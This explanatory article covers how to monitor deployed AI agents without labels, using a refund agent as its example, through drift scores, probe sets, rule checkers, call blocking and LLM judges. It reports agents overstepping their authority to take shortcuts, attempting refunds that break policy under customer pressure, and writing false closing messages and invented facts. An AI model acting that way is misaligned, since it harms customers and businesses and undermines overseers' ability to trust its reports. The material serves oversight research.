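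The researchers built two artificial sets of about 1,000 requests to match a week of real traffic. They preserved many of the relationships between variables in the first set and drew every variable independently in the second. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the first set scored 0.917 and the second 0.897. Combining 21 one-variable distances hardly helped the score detect the missing relationships.

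ProxyDrift measures requests, not whether the agent handled them well. When Levit and colleagues tested which variables predicted a thumbs up or down from users, only seven of the 21 had a stable relationship with the rating, and even those improved the predictions only slightly. The score was useful for a narrower purpose, showing that an old hand-made test set no longer resembled real traffic, with a match of 0.284. When the team switched to requests that resembled real traffic, a judge model's rating of the agent's accuracy fell from 4.29 to 3.71 out of 5, so the old test set had probably made the agent look better than it was.

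Composite scores can hide a serious problem even when people do the scoring. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Their "stability index", which is unrelated to Rath's, averages human ratings of nine aspects of each interview. After adjustment for differences between reviewers, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026, even though the rate of critical failures climbed from 2.8% to 6.3% during that period before falling to 2.5%.

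### Errors in the baseline

These scores partly address Rath's complaint that agent behaviour has many dimensions, but they don't supply the missing ground truth. Like PSI, they measure distance from a baseline, and an agent can be wrong without moving away from it.

In the refund example, if the agent keeps following the old policy after the limit is shortened, the Agent Stability Index could react only through the components that depend on labels or human intervention. The reasoning monitor and the anchor texts would not detect this, and AMDM would react only if angry customers lowered one of its scores.

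The baseline may also contain errors. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes seven runs of an unchanged research agent on the same 18 questions. In six of them, the agent read Amazon's accounts for the wrong period. A drift score with these runs as its baseline would treat that mistake as normal, and might raise an alarm if someone fixed it. Baseline results can also vary even when the agent is unchanged. In this test, the agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria per run, and between 15 and 28 criteria switched between pass and fail from one run to the next.

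A drift score can still help a team decide which traces to read. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that compares groups of agent runs and highlights actions that are more common in one group than in the others. People then inspect those actions and decide whether they are suspicious. The refund team could compare February's runs with March's. If the agent had started making more payments without an identity check, the tool would highlight them, but it would also highlight a harmless change, such as checking each order a second time. A person who knows the refund policy could tell the two apart within minutes.

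## How can one tell whether the model changed or the requests did?

If the refund agent escalated 10% of requests in February and escalates 15% now, a drift score on live traffic can't show whether the model changed or the requests did.

A probe set can separate the two because its requests stay the same. Any change in the responses beyond random variation must therefore come from the system. If the agent escalates the probes as often as it did in February, the extra live escalations probably come from a change in the requests, or from a part of the system that the probes don't exercise. An early example is *ChatLog* (2023), which asked ChatGPT the same questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals.

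### Designing the probes

The team first chooses a set of requests, which for the refund agent might include a cracked kettle on day 19, the same kettle on day 31, an unwanted gift and a customer who refuses the identity check. A few borderline cases are useful because an agent that has become slightly less likely to grant refunds will probably still grant the obvious ones.

Each probe needs several runs. If an unchanged agent escalates a certain probe 20% of the time, two single runs will have different outcomes 32% of the time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured this noise in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, using a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of the answers changed. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% was a real change.

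The probes should use the same temperature as the live agent. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero it always picks the most probable one, which removes most of the noise, but Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that this checks only the most likely continuation. If the chance that the agent verifies identity before paying fell from 90% to 60%, it might still verify every time at temperature zero. Zero also doesn't guarantee identical replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* explains that the model's calculations vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests in the same batch.

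The team also has to freeze what the tools return, because otherwise a change in the order database could look like a change in the model. The agent should get the recorded order, policy and identity result each time, and its payments should go to a dummy function. The date must stay fixed too, because a kettle delivered 19 days ago will be past the 30-day limit two weeks later. If the agent has a memory, the team should reset it before each run.

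A changed agent may make a tool call that the recordings don't cover. A simulated shop with a fixed database can answer such calls, or the team can count them as a separate outcome. The team can also run a second copy of the probes with live tools. If only the results from that copy change, the cause is probably in the tools or their data.

Finally, the team compares the new runs with a stored baseline, which it has to rebuild after a planned version change. Suppose the agent paid in 9 out of 10 runs of one probe in February and pays in 3 out of 10 now. A permutation test pools the 20 results, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and repeats this many times. The groups differ by six or more payments in about 2% of the splits, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 25 probes, separate tests at the 5% level would average more than one false alarm per round. It's better to combine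 the probes into one statistic and shuffle the results only within each probe.

### Comparing texts

Outcomes are easy to count, but an agent rarely writes the same reply twice. Gao and colleagues compare replies with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which requires only a measure of how similar two replies are, known as a kernel. Let p and p′ be two baseline replies to the same probe, q and q′ two current replies, and k the kernel. Then

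MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

where E is the average over such pairs, and the result is averaged over the probes. If nothing has changed, a baseline reply resembles a current one as much as it resembles another baseline reply, so the terms cancel. If the agent has changed, replies from different periods are less alike, and MMD rises above zero. A permutation test then shows how large a value chance could produce.

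Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose the baseline replies are "refund issued today" and "refund issued now", and the current ones are "claim refused today" and "claim refused now". Within each period, two of the three words match, so the similarity is 2/3. The average similarity across periods is 1/6. MMD adds the two within-period similarities and subtracts twice the cross-period average, which gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 2/6 = 1.

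With a simpler kernel that equals 1 for identical results and 0 otherwise, MMD becomes Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ)², which is closely related to PSI. This works for three outcomes, but a small sample of long replies may contain no two identical texts, and then every term is zero.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with about ten samples per prompt. They altered five models by storing the weights at lower precision or by adding a watermark to the output. The median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The test detected the mildest reduction in precision much less often.

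They also trained a model further on code and then gave it the Wikipedia prompts. After a single pass through the training data, the test detected the change more than half the time. This suggests that a probe set needn't cover the exact area in which the provider changed the model.

In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints had a different output distribution from the weights Meta had published. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.) But a different distribution isn't necessarily worse. On coding problems, MMD explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference between two endpoints.

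### Tracking log probabilities

Detecting a small change from sampled text takes many samples. If the probability of one token falls from 60% to 58%, a team would need more than 9,000 samples per window to have an 80% chance of noticing. Some APIs return the logarithm of each likely token's probability, where a team can see such a change much more directly.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses this to make a very cheap probe. The probe sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The test compares two windows of samples by taking the absolute difference in each token's mean log probability and averaging these differences over the tokens. A permutation test sets the limit above which the result counts as a change.

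The researchers compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five models, with ten samples per prompt. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The alterations included some very small ones, such as a single step of further training, which few shops would notice in practice.

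The method also can't identify what changed, such as whether it was the model or the hardware. One of the 37 changes it flagged on live endpoints was probably superficial, since the tokens' names changed but their probabilities didn't. The researchers wrote to four providers, but two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, so silent updates may be much more common at some providers than at others.

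The test also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Where they're available, the team could run the test every hour and start the full probe set when it raises an alarm.

### Probing the choice of tools

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) applies MMD to tool calls instead of text. It uses 20 probes, each offering several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which tool the model picks in each of 50 samples. Models have stable preferences among these tools, so how often they pick each one can be used to identify them. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself.

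Wang and colleagues designed the tool-based test because providers often add hidden instructions to a request. When they added three versions of such instructions to each of five unchanged models, the text-based MMD test reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the tool-based test did so in one. These are false alarms if the purpose is to catch a provider that has substituted a cheaper model. But the refund team would probably want to know about a hidden instruction, since it could change how the team's agent treats customers. The team could look for one by comparing the number of input tokens the provider reports with its own count for the same message. In a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% deviated from the model's official template.

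Each of these probes tests a single tool choice. A model could keep its preferences among calendar tools and still start issuing refunds before verifying identity, so the team would need its own probes for complete refund runs.

### Did ChatGPT get worse?

In the best-known use of fixed prompts, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks and reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. Their report led to a dispute about what a change in the responses means, with many readers taking it as proof that OpenAI had degraded the model.

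Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected to the paper in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. All 500 numbers in the paper's first version were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task.

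Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results are probably compatible, because Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with small factors, while most of the new composites could be recognised by dividing by 2, 3 or 5. In the revised paper, the average reply also shrank from 638 characters to four, because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6%, so the missing reasoning could account for about 24 points of the 33-point drop.

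The coding results depended even more on the scoring. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% in the March version to 10% in the June version, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct programs instead rose from 52% to 70%. They also tested an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. With GPT-4, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the agent's software could not read the March version's replies.

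Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the original test gave no evidence of lost capability. But they agreed that changed behaviour can break a product, which is often what matters for monitoring. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether either model was improving in general.

The refund team could easily repeat the mistake with the primes. If every probe were a valid claim, an agent that had started to pay everyone would get a perfect score. The team should include requests that should be refused, and keep the raw responses so that it can score format and decisions separately.

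### Faults at the provider

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third, a compiler fault, could exclude the most probable token from consideration.

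Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. It planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

The routing bug would also have been hard to catch with a customer's probes. It affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, so 250 probes would have included two bad replies on average. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, after Anthropic changed how it balanced its load. Even that is hard to detect with MMD, because MMD is a squared distance. If 16% of the replies come from a faulty system, MMD is only 0.16², or 2.6%, of what it would be if all of them did. In a similar test, Wang and colleagues sent 1,000 queries per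 endpoint and could not detect that GPT-4o-mini was answering half the requests meant for GPT-4o.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. A team that sent all its probes in one session could have missed the bug or concluded that every request was affected. Sending probes in separate sessions spread over the day would give a fairer sample.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. This was one of three changes behind the tool's faults that March and April, along with the idle-session bug and the instruction to keep answers short. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users complained and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic explains that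 each of the three changes affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

Probes sent through the complete product instead of straight to the API might have caught the shorter answers, but they would have caught the idle-session bug only if a probe had paused for more than an hour and then continued. The refund agent could have the same kind of fault when customers answer a question after a long break. The setup and hardware that handle a test also matter. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how OpenAI, when it investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, moved all internal use to the setup that outside customers had and ran extra evaluations across its combinations of clusters and hardware.

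### What fixed probes miss

Probes become less representative as the business changes. If the shop starts selling furniture, the agent's results on probes written for kettles and gifts could stay stable while it mishandles requests about damaged sofas. The team can add new probes from recent traffic, but each needs its own baseline. If the team runs the old and new sets side by side for a few weeks, it can keep monitoring while it collects the new baselines.

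Long tasks are hard to repeat many times. Wang and colleagues could run 1,000 queries because each asked for one tool call. If a coding agent works for an hour per task, running 25 probes ten times each would take 250 hours of running time for a single comparison. Teams will therefore tend to have few long probes, even though an early difference has the most room to grow in a long run.

A provider could also treat probes differently from real requests. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 probes, and it passed on those but failed on 12 it hadn't seen. Most providers have little reason to do this, but if a team suspects its provider of it, the team can keep some probes private and replace them regularly.

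The probes still cannot detect concept drift. After the shop shortens its limit for damaged goods, the frozen policy lookup still returns 30 days, so the agent still pays for the kettle on day 19 and every comparison with February passes. With a live policy lookup, a healthy agent would start refusing to pay and trigger an alarm, while an agent using an old copy of the policy would show no change. Someone who knows about the new limit has to decide that this probe's answer should change.

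## Which failures can be caught by rules, without knowing the right answer?

Many wrong runs break a rule that a program can check on the trace. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund. This rule applies to every refund, so the program can catch a violation without a label for the run, even if nobody knows whether the customer's kettle was really cracked.

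### Conditions a program can check

| Kind of rule | Example for the refund agent | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and schema | The order exists, and the refund is no larger than its total | The refund call and the order record |
| Order of steps | No refund before the identity check succeeds | The sequence of calls |
| Permission | No refund above $200 without staff approval, and only to the original payment method | The refund call, the order record and any approval |
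| Claim and record | If the closing message confirms a refund, the payment records contain it | The message and the payment records |
| Support | Every date, amount and time limit in the message appears in a tool result | The message and the tool results |

Agents often break such rules, at least in simulations. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), tau2-bench counts a run as successful if the final database is right and certain written statements about the run are true. A run could pass and still break a rule along the way. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) checked runs from a later version of the benchmark against its policies and found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some of these runs presumably failed the benchmark's own checks too.

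A schema lists the tools that exist and the arguments each one accepts. A call that breaks the schema isn't always harmful. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) describes an airline agent that called a non-existent tool named "think" but followed every airline policy. A schema check can also miss a harmful call, such as the refund in the earlier example, which was paid on order 4417 instead of 4471. A rule that the refunded order must match the one in the customer's request would catch that error.

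Permission rules matter most when a customer pressures the agent to break policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a shop allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a PayPal refund. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, even though the policy was in its instructions. The paper's system, Agent-C, compared the payment method in the tool call with the order record and blocked the refund.

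Comparing the agent's claims with records would catch the false closing messages that Advani found in almost half of failed airline and retail runs. The program first has to identify the claim, which is easier if the agent reports its result in a fixed field instead of free text. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* similarly adds a tool through which the agent asks for the customer's permission, so that the answer is structured data instead of a sentence.

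Support rules, which check that an answer's claims appear in its sources, catch invented facts. Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026) describes a developer asking a conference assistant about famous speakers. The assistant's tool call returned only the names of conference tracks, but the assistant listed Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and a company founder who doesn't exist as speakers. The answer looked well founded because the log included a tool call. A check that every named person appears in the tool's output or the table of speakers would have caught the error.

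*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested a similar rule on 1,917 runs in which models answered questions about code repositories. With an ordinary prompt, about half of Qwen3.5-397B's answers were correct, but the tool results didn't fully support any of the correct ones. The model had probably remembered the answers from training. For the refund agent, a correct answer from memory is still a warning sign, because it may become wrong when the policy changes.

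Passing this rule proves little. A refusal passes automatically if it mentions nothing that needs support. When Elkoussy and Perez also had a language model judge whether the tool results supported each answer, it accepted 6.4% of answers, while the rule accepted 20.9%. A rule that only looks for matching numbers would accept the refund agent's promise to return the money within 60 days, because the number 60 appears in the order total.

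### An order rule as a state machine

A state machine is a program that is in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them as events arrive. A state machine for the rule "no refund before the identity check succeeds" needs three states and starts in "unverified". The table gives the next state for each event.

| Current state | Identity check succeeds | Identity check fails | Refund call | Any other step |
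|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Verified | Unverified | Violation | Unverified |
| Verified | Verified | Unverified | Verified | Verified |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Here is the machine on the kettle trace and on a bad trace in which the agent pays first.

| Step | Good trace | State after | Bad trace | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Unverified | Request | Unverified |
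| 2 | Look up order | Unverified | Look up order | Unverified |
| 3 | Look up policy | Unverified | Look up policy | Unverified |
| 4 | Written reasoning | Unverified | Written reasoning | Unverified |
| 5 | Verify identity: match | Verified | Issue refund | Violation |
| 6 | Issue refund | Verified | Verify identity: match | Violation |
| 7 | Final message | Verified | Final message | Violation |

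The machine finds the violation at step 5, which PSI on tool shares would miss, and the later identity check doesn't erase it.

The rule still allows a customer to verify their own identity and then claim a refund on someone else's order. Kamath and colleagues prevent this by also requiring that the verified person owns the order. Their version applies even to reading an order, so it would reject the good trace at step 2. Whether a trace breaks a rule therefore depends on what the shop's policy requires.

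This machine can run while the agent works, because it recognises a violation as soon as the agent tries to pay. Elkoussy and Perez point out that other rules, such as one requiring that a confirmation message eventually follow every refund, can only be checked once the run ends. Limits on rates, such as a maximum share of refunds above $100 over a week, need a program that counts across runs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that the simplest logic for rules about past events can't express such limits.

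### Stopping a call before it runs

A program that recognises a forbidden call in time can also block it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user for approval. The refund team could write a rule that checks every refund call and sends those above $200 to staff.

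Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave a coding agent 25 kinds of risky instruction. Their rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run, or 79%. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs that came from two kinds of instruction, because those programs didn't contain the flaw being tested. Excluding those programs, the rate was 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and found about one in six harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test is weak evidence that such rules would catch risks nobody has described.

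In tests with a robot, the rules prevented every hazard in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took only a few milliseconds.

AgentSpec did less well in an outside test on customer service. Kamath and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, and it kept to the policy in 38% of runs without enforcement, 84% with AgentSpec and 100% with their own system, Agent-C, which makes the model try again when a proposed call would break a rule. They also wrote the AgentSpec rules used in the comparison.

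Rejecting a forbidden call can also help the agent complete the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four rules on tau2-bench's 50 airline tasks, where the tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. The rules checked the database before each change and rejected forbidden calls with a reason, so the agent could try something else. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

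Nearly all the gain came from one cancellation rule, whose 161 rejections were all correct. Only 5% of another rule's rejections were correct. Rejection counts alone don't show this difference, so someone has to review a sample of each rule's rejections. The rules added little in the retail domain, where the tools themselves reject forbidden calls. The refund team could likewise build its most important rules into the payment function.

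How the system responds to a violation also affects compliance. Elkoussy and Perez tried blocking the call and issuing a warning, but letting the agent override the block by repeating the call. This improved compliance for five of seven models. When they instead ended the run after three violations of the same rule, three of the seven complied less than with no enforcement, because they had no chance to recover.

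A blocked refund leaves a record of the agent's mistake, even though it doesn't show whether the customer deserved the money, so the team can still count violations each week after it starts preventing them.

### Going further than the task requires

An agent can break a permission rule without any pressure from a customer. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that exceed their authority because extra access looks useful. This "drift" happens within a single run and isn't a change between two periods. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent searches a manager's mailbox for more material. The refund agent might similarly read a customer's entire order history to decide about one kettle.

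The benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. A rule detects overstepping by comparing every tool call with a list of forbidden calls and arguments, while a language model judges whether the agent completed the task. Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, the more capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of tasks, but only 40% without overstepping.

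The shortcuts were usually avoidable, since at least one model completed 86% of the tasks without using them. However, a person who audited 20 tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70% of them. Cao and colleagues also designed the tasks to tempt the agents, so the rates don't estimate how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary use.

A low violation rate can also mean that the agent is completing few tasks. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed just 27% of tasks. When the researchers made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan its work before acting, it overstepped in 8% of runs, down from 61%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. The refund team should therefore track both violations and completed requests.

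### Old data that look complete

Some failures start in a tool. In one example from Pandey's list of seven ways agents fail in production, a service that supplied customer profiles began to time out. The system fell back on cached or default values, which had the right format but lacked important fields. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the logs showed no failures. The team found the cause only when it compared delays in the service with shifts in the decisions.

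A similar failure occurred in a system that had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Under heavy load, it skipped some of the data and used a simpler model. The response times still looked normal, but some decisions were wrong.

Rules can catch both failures if the tools log their actions. The refund team could require that every order record contain its delivery date and the time of its last update, and flag any run that used a fallback. It could also require the policy version in the trace to match the current one. That would catch an agent working from an old copy of the policy, a failure that neither PSI nor the frozen probes detect.

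Pandey proposes monitoring the share of tool calls that return partial data. In his simulation, this share rose from 4% to 58% over four stages, while accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%. His monitor raised an alarm at the second stage, when the share reached 22%. But the simulation marked the partial calls for the monitor, and recognising them is the hard part in practice.

### Comparing two requests

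A metamorphic test compares a system's answers to two related requests and doesn't require the right answer to either. For example, the refund agent should make the same decision about the cracked kettle whether the request arrives by email or through a web form. If the two decisions differ and only one is acceptable, at least one of them is wrong. If 10% of such pairs disagree, at least 5% of the decisions are wrong. This gives the team a minimum error rate without labels, but not a maximum, because the agent could make the same mistake in both channels.

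Pandey reports a case from a service that decided whether a user could access a resource. The web interface sent the question in ordinary language with some context, while the API sent structured fields, and the model gave different decisions on the same question. Each channel looked acceptable on its own. The team found the problem by sending the same requests through both. Pandey measures agreement as

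AR = pairs with the same decision / all pairs

He then multiplies the agreement rate by the average similarity of the two texts, which is questionable. If every pair received the same decision but the texts had an average similarity of 0.7, the score would be 0.7 instead of 1. The agreement rate alone is easier to interpret.

As with probes, some pairs will disagree by chance, so the team should check whether runs in different channels disagree more often than repeated runs in the same channel.

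A similar test can check an explanation. Pandey describes a risk model whose explanations gave geography as the main reason for its decisions, although changing the geography hardly affected the predictions. If the refund agent writes that it refused a request for being too late, the team can rerun the case with a more recent delivery date. If the agent still refuses, lateness was not the only reason, and may not have been a reason at all.

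These cases are plausible, but the evidence for them is Pandey's account, which includes no production data. In his coverage table, his framework detects all seven failures and no standard metric detects more than two, but these ratings are his own judgement. His experiments tested four of the seven on synthetic traces, and he checked the disagreement between channels only "qualitatively".

### What the rules miss

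Rules catch only the failures that someone anticipated. Sentry notes that developers usually add a check for invented speakers only after they have seen that failure. Language models can help draft rules, but they have the same problem. In tests of AgentSpec, rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of risky code, and some of the misses involved sensitive files that weren't in o1's examples.

The trace may also lack the necessary facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look proper but break a policy because of something the agent couldn't see. For example, the shop's finance department might have frozen refunds to an account under investigation, but the order lookup doesn't show the freeze. To catch such a refund, the program would need access to the finance department's records.

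Rules need maintenance too. If the shop shortens its limit for damaged goods but nobody updates the rule, the program will keep approving refunds that the new policy forbids.

A run can obey every rule and still be wrong. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke none of the encoded rules but completed 80% of retail tasks and 44% of airline tasks. Some of the airline failures may be errors in the benchmark, since Reddy and colleagues mention labelling errors in an earlier release of tau2-bench's airline tasks. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests on artificial tasks with known answers, Qwen3-Next-80B had an average compliance score of 0.87 out of 1 but got 43% of the answers right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% right, although it passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its steps.

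The kettle trace could pass all five kinds of check in the first table even if the customer had broken the kettle. If the customer had sent a blurred photograph, someone would still have to judge whether the agent should have accepted it or escalated the request.

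## Can another model's verdict, or agreement between runs, stand in for labels?

The shop can't afford to have people review every trace for the questions that rules leave open. It could instead use an LLM judge, a language model asked to grade a run or an output. If the judge were right often enough, the team could count errors each week almost as if it had labels. The team could also use agreement as a substitute, either by repeating a run to see whether the results match or by asking several judges and inferring their accuracy from how often they agree.

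### What goes into the judge's prompt

The team can give the judge only the customer's request and the closing message, the whole trace, or the trace together with the shop's records. It can ask the judge for an overall verdict or supply a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the agent verified identity before paying". A step-level judge grades each step separately. A pairwise judge compares two runs on the same request and picks the better one, which helps when choosing between two versions of the agent's instructions but doesn't provide an error rate, because both runs may be wrong.

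Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how much the judge's prompt matters, using a simulated support desk much like the refund agent's shop. The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. It assessed 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by planting one error in a correct run. One prompt contained only the request and the reply, while the other contained every step and an instruction to check each one. Four of the six kinds of error, such as a refund without an eligibility check, left the reply unchanged.

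The table shows how often each version flagged a run. The "difference" columns show that rate minus the rate at which the same version flagged the matching correct runs, in percentage points.

| Planted error | Reply only | Difference | Every step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, right outcome | 43% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Reply unchanged, wrong outcome | 73% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
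| Invented promise in the reply | 50% | 16 | 18% | 18 |
| Agent stopped early | 100% | 66 | 96% | 96 |
| None (correct runs) | 33% | | 0% | |

A detection rate of 73% is misleading without the difference column. When the reply was unchanged, the reply-only judge received exactly the same prompt for the faulty run as for the correct one, so it flagged both equally often. Its flags mostly reflected the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but no correct runs in three of the other five scenarios. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 99% of the errors, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. A team should therefore always test a judge on correct runs that resemble the faulty ones.

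The step-checking judge did much better, but 100 correct runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of the shop's runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

Even with every step in its prompt, the judge rarely checked the reply. One reply ended with a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but the trace showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found them in order and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It always caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Telling the judge to assess only the reply, while still showing it every step, reduced its average difference from 100 points to 69 on errors that left the reply unchanged.

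Real errors may be harder to detect than planted ones. Mohammadi also let the 14B model run the support desk itself for 60 requests. A rule checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught only six of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written something that read like a resolution.

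A judge does have one advantage over a drift score, because the team can put the current refund policy in the judge's prompt. If the agent still follows the old limit for damaged goods, a judge given the new limit could flag the error on the first affected run.

### Checking the judge's evidence

Newer models make better judges, but they still need the right evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in a personal assistant's runs and paired each faulty run with a clean one, giving 637 pairs. Every judge used GPT-5.6 Sol.

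| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Autorubric, response only | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, final state | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, full trace added | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |

Sauron is the researchers' own system, developed by Scale AI, where most of them work. One part searches the trace and the final state of the environment for evidence and makes claims about it, such as "the lookup returned $200". A second part checks each claim against its source, and would reject this one if the recorded result was $250. Sauron marks a criterion as met only if verified claims support it.

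Comparing the trace with the final state was important in pairs where the agent's action appeared in the trace but had not changed anything in the environment. Even with the full trace, Autorubric and Gandalf flagged the clean versions of these runs slightly more often than the faulty ones. Sauron separated them perfectly. For the refund agent, this would be a payment that the tool reported as accepted but that never reached the payment records. A judge would need those records to notice that the payment was missing.

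Sauron also did well on 100 natural runs, where it matched human labels on all but 65 of 2,586 criteria. The researchers read those 65 cases and found that only three were disagreements about facts. The rest were about how to interpret the criterion, and Sauron had usually applied it more strictly. For example, if a criterion in the refund rubric is that the agent "explained the decision", one grader might accept "your item is outside the return period", while another might require the number of days. The team should therefore test its rubric's wording on real traces before relying on the scores.

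Sauron cost about $0.21 per run in the planted-fault test, or about $210 a day at 1,000 runs a day. The response-only judge cost $0.02 per run, but it flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones.

### Finding errors in long traces

Without a rubric listing what to look for, a judge has to find the errors itself, which is much harder in a long trace. The standard test of this is *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Human annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, some from agents answering research questions and others from agents fixing software. A judge has to name both the kind of error and the step where it occurred. The best of the eight models tested did this with 18% accuracy on the research traces and 5% on the coding traces. Three of the models couldn't process the coding traces because these averaged more than 600,000 tokens.

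Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, later tried newer models and found that judging the whole trace at once still worked badly. Their framework instead grades each model call and tool call separately, then assesses the whole run. The table compares these results with those from Sanayei and colleagues, who also ran TRAIL.

| Source | Judge | Research traces | Coding traces |
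|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 18% | 5% |
| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4, whole trace | 15% | 1% |
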